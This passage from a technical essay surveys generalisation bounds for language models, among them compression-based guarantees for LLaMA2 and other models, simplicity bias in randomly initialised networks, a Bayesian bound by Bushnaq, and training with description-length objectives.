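| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Compressed training | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| Even guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

The good model had a useless guarantee, and the model with a meaningful guarantee often wrote ungrammatical text.

There are far more tokens than documents, but tokens are not independent, because each depends on the ones before it. In their 2024 paper, Lotfi and colleagues solved this problem by comparing the model's loss at each position in the text with its expected loss if one drew the next token again. Whatever came before, the difference is zero on average, which is enough for the differences to cancel over a long text much as independent errors would. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they could use ordinary models and simply round each weight to two bits. For Meta's LLaMA2 models, the guarantees were:

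| Model | Loss in bits per token | Wrong first choice of token |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| 13 billion weights | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| 70 billion weights | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Even guessing | 14.97 | 99.99% |

The largest model has the weakest guarantee because of its length. If Δ is 18 bits, the length term adds about 1.1 bits for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest.

These guarantees cover new continuations of contexts in the sample, not new contexts. For example, if the text contains "She put the cup on the table", they cover the model's loss if the sentence had ended in "shelf", but not its loss on an unrelated sentence. Lotfi and colleagues reply that a context usually has many possible continuations, so a model cannot do well on new ones just by memorising. They also found that an estimate of the quantity they bound had a 97.9% correlation with the accuracy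 of GPT-2 models on other tasks. This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because they compared only a few sizes of one model, and almost any two measures that improve with size would correlate strongly.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the bound by taking into account how much the loss varies from token to token. They measure loss in nats, which are 1.44 bits each. With C for the description length in nats divided by the number of training tokens, the loss on redrawn tokens exceeds the training loss by at most

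C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C,

plus the accuracy lost by rounding the weights. Here V is the number of possible tokens, and Σ measures the variation in loss. In a typical case, a model has 20 training tokens per weight, which is roughly the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed amount of computation. If each weight takes three bits, C is about 0.1, and the whole gap is at most 1.8 nats. The training loss is about 2 nats, so the guarantee is 3.8, compared with 11 for guessing. In other words, the model is as uncertain on its training text as if it were choosing among 7 equally likely tokens, and the guarantee puts this number at 45 at most on redrawn tokens, out of 50,000. The real gap is usually tiny when a model sees each text only once, so the bound is still very loose.

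The number of bits per weight is now the main obstacle. Qiu and colleagues reduce it by describing how a network learned instead of its final weights:

1. A student network with known starting weights generates candidate training texts from a random seed.
2. A teacher network, trained on real data, selects one candidate in such a way that the selected texts follow the teacher's own distribution.
3. The student trains on the selected text, and the process repeats.

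Anyone can regenerate the candidates from the seed, so the description only has to record which one the teacher selected at each step. If the teacher and student agree, almost any candidate will do, so recording the choice takes hardly any bits. If the student produces the selected kind of text only once in a thousand tries, recording the choice takes about ten bits.

In Finzi and colleagues' formula, going from four bits per weight to one reduces the guaranteed gap from about 2.1 nats to 0.7. Qiu and colleagues report that their bound is tighter than the previous best for models with a billion weights, even assuming that rounding to four bits loses no accuracy. Their bound also improves as models grow, because the number of bits per weight falls. For a fixed loss, the total description gets shorter as the number of weights grows a hundredfold. The number of weights is thus a poor measure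 of description length, although Fortnow uses it as one. Qiu and colleagues note that the saving is partly due to the extra computation needed to run a larger student.

The guarantee covers only the student, not the teacher that learned directly from real data. Qiu and colleagues calculate the length of the description without producing it, because producing it could take time exponential in the disagreement between the two networks. The method is therefore impractical for storing models, but the bound is still valid.

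All these bounds concern the average loss on the next token. A model with a low loss can still generate false statements, and Finzi and colleagues suggest that bounding the quality of generated text may be more relevant.

Two more recent papers give bounds for what models do after pretraining. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training in which an automatic checker scores the model's answers. The pretrained model exists before this training starts, so the description only has to include the changes to its weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) covers optimised prompts, which need far fewer bits than networks. With 50,000 possible tokens, a 50-token prompt takes about 780 bits to describe, or fewer under a prior that suits the task. Both methods need examples that the pretrained model has not seen.

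### Whether networks already favour simple rules

The fact that a trained network has a short description doesn't explain why training finds such networks. One possible explanation is that networks favour simple functions even before training. Goldblum and colleagues found in 2023 that language models give higher probability to simple number sequences than to complex ones, even when their weights are random. The result for random weights is evidence only about the starting point of training, and it may partly reflect a tendency to repeat, which is a much narrower preference than one for short programs.

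Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied this preference in networks that compute functions of a few bits. With seven input bits there are 2^128 possible functions, almost all of them complex, but networks with random weights compute simple ones far more often than if functions were picked uniformly at random. When the researchers weakened this preference by changing the scale of the random weights, the networks generalised worse on simple targets. By combining the preference with how well each function fits the data, they also predicted fairly accurately which functions SGD would find. This is much harder to test for large networks on natural data, because nobody can list the functions they might compute.

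Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, derives a bound for networks that resembles Solomonoff's. It applies to a learner that starts with all weight settings in some range equally likely, updates their probabilities by Bayes's rule after every label, and lets them all vote on the next one. For any weight setting w and any tolerance ε, the expected loss over N labels is at most

C + Nε + the expected loss of w on the same labels.

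The length term C is −log₂ of the fraction of weight settings whose predictions stay within ε bits of w's on every possible input. If only 100 of a network's 1,000 weights matter, and each of those must be correct to ten binary digits, C is 1,000 bits, whereas it would be 10,000 if all the weights mattered. Functions that leave many weights free therefore have a small length term, like short programs.

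The bound does not require i.i.d. inputs. It still holds if a classifier learns from outdoor photographs and then receives indoor ones, but it is small only if some weight setting classifies both well. The guarantee assumes that the learner keeps updating on the new labels, so it does not cover a deployed network whose weights no longer change.

Bushnaq would like to show that learning with networks is almost equivalent to learning with programs under a time limit. He thinks programs can probably match networks up to a constant, because a program can simulate a network. The converse is likely false in general, since his definition of a network includes families of polynomials, and not all of these can simulate a general-purpose computer. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can, but he couldn't prove the converse for them because it is hard to keep unused weights from interfering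 with the computation.

A more basic objection is that SGD does not combine the predictions of all weight settings, as the Bayesian learner does. It follows a single path from its starting point and may never reach a large region of good settings. For example, ordinary training fails to learn hidden parity, even though a small circuit computes it. Experiments by Mingard and colleagues suggest that SGD can behave much like the Bayesian learner on some small problems, but hidden parity remains a counterexample.

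Some researchers regard deep learning itself as a practical form of program synthesis. Their best evidence comes from studying how trained networks compute their answers. Nanda and colleagues (2023) examined a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113 on about 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorised these pairs and did badly on the rest, then much later began to get the rest right. By then, its weights contained an algorithm that represented each number as an angle and added the angles using trigonometric identities.

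The network had found a general method, but it was not the short program `(a+b)%113`. Gradient descent seems to favour methods it can build up gradually, which may be far from the shortest. Researchers have found recognisable algorithms in other networks too, but they publish the cases they manage to understand, so we can infer little from these cases about how much of a large model works this way.

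### Training networks to minimise description length

One can favour short descriptions explicitly by making description length part of the training objective. Lan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, training recurrent networks on formal languages, such as strings of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They minimised the total length of a two-part code in which the network was the rule. They used an evolutionary search instead of gradients because the number of connections cannot change gradually.

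The researchers found networks small enough to understand completely. Many were perfectly accurate, and the researchers could prove that these were correct on strings of every length. Such networks have most of the advantages of short programs, including readability, but the search that finds them would be far too slow for a model with a billion weights.

In 2024, Lan, Chemla and Katzir examined why ordinary training does not find such solutions. For one simple formal language, they showed that the network computing the correct rule is not an optimum of the usual loss. A finite sample contains some string lengths more often than others by chance, and a network can lower its loss by fitting these chance differences. Common penalties on large weights did not make the correct network an optimum, but adding description length to the loss did.

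Shaw and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to transformers in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*. They proved that, for some description-length objectives, the best solution compresses any data set as well as the shortest program, up to a constant, as the limits on the transformer's size and running time grow. They also constructed a version that gradient descent can optimise.

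On an algorithmic task, this objective favoured a simple solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers failed to find it when training started from random weights. Making an objective differentiable does not ensure that following its gradients leads to the short solution.
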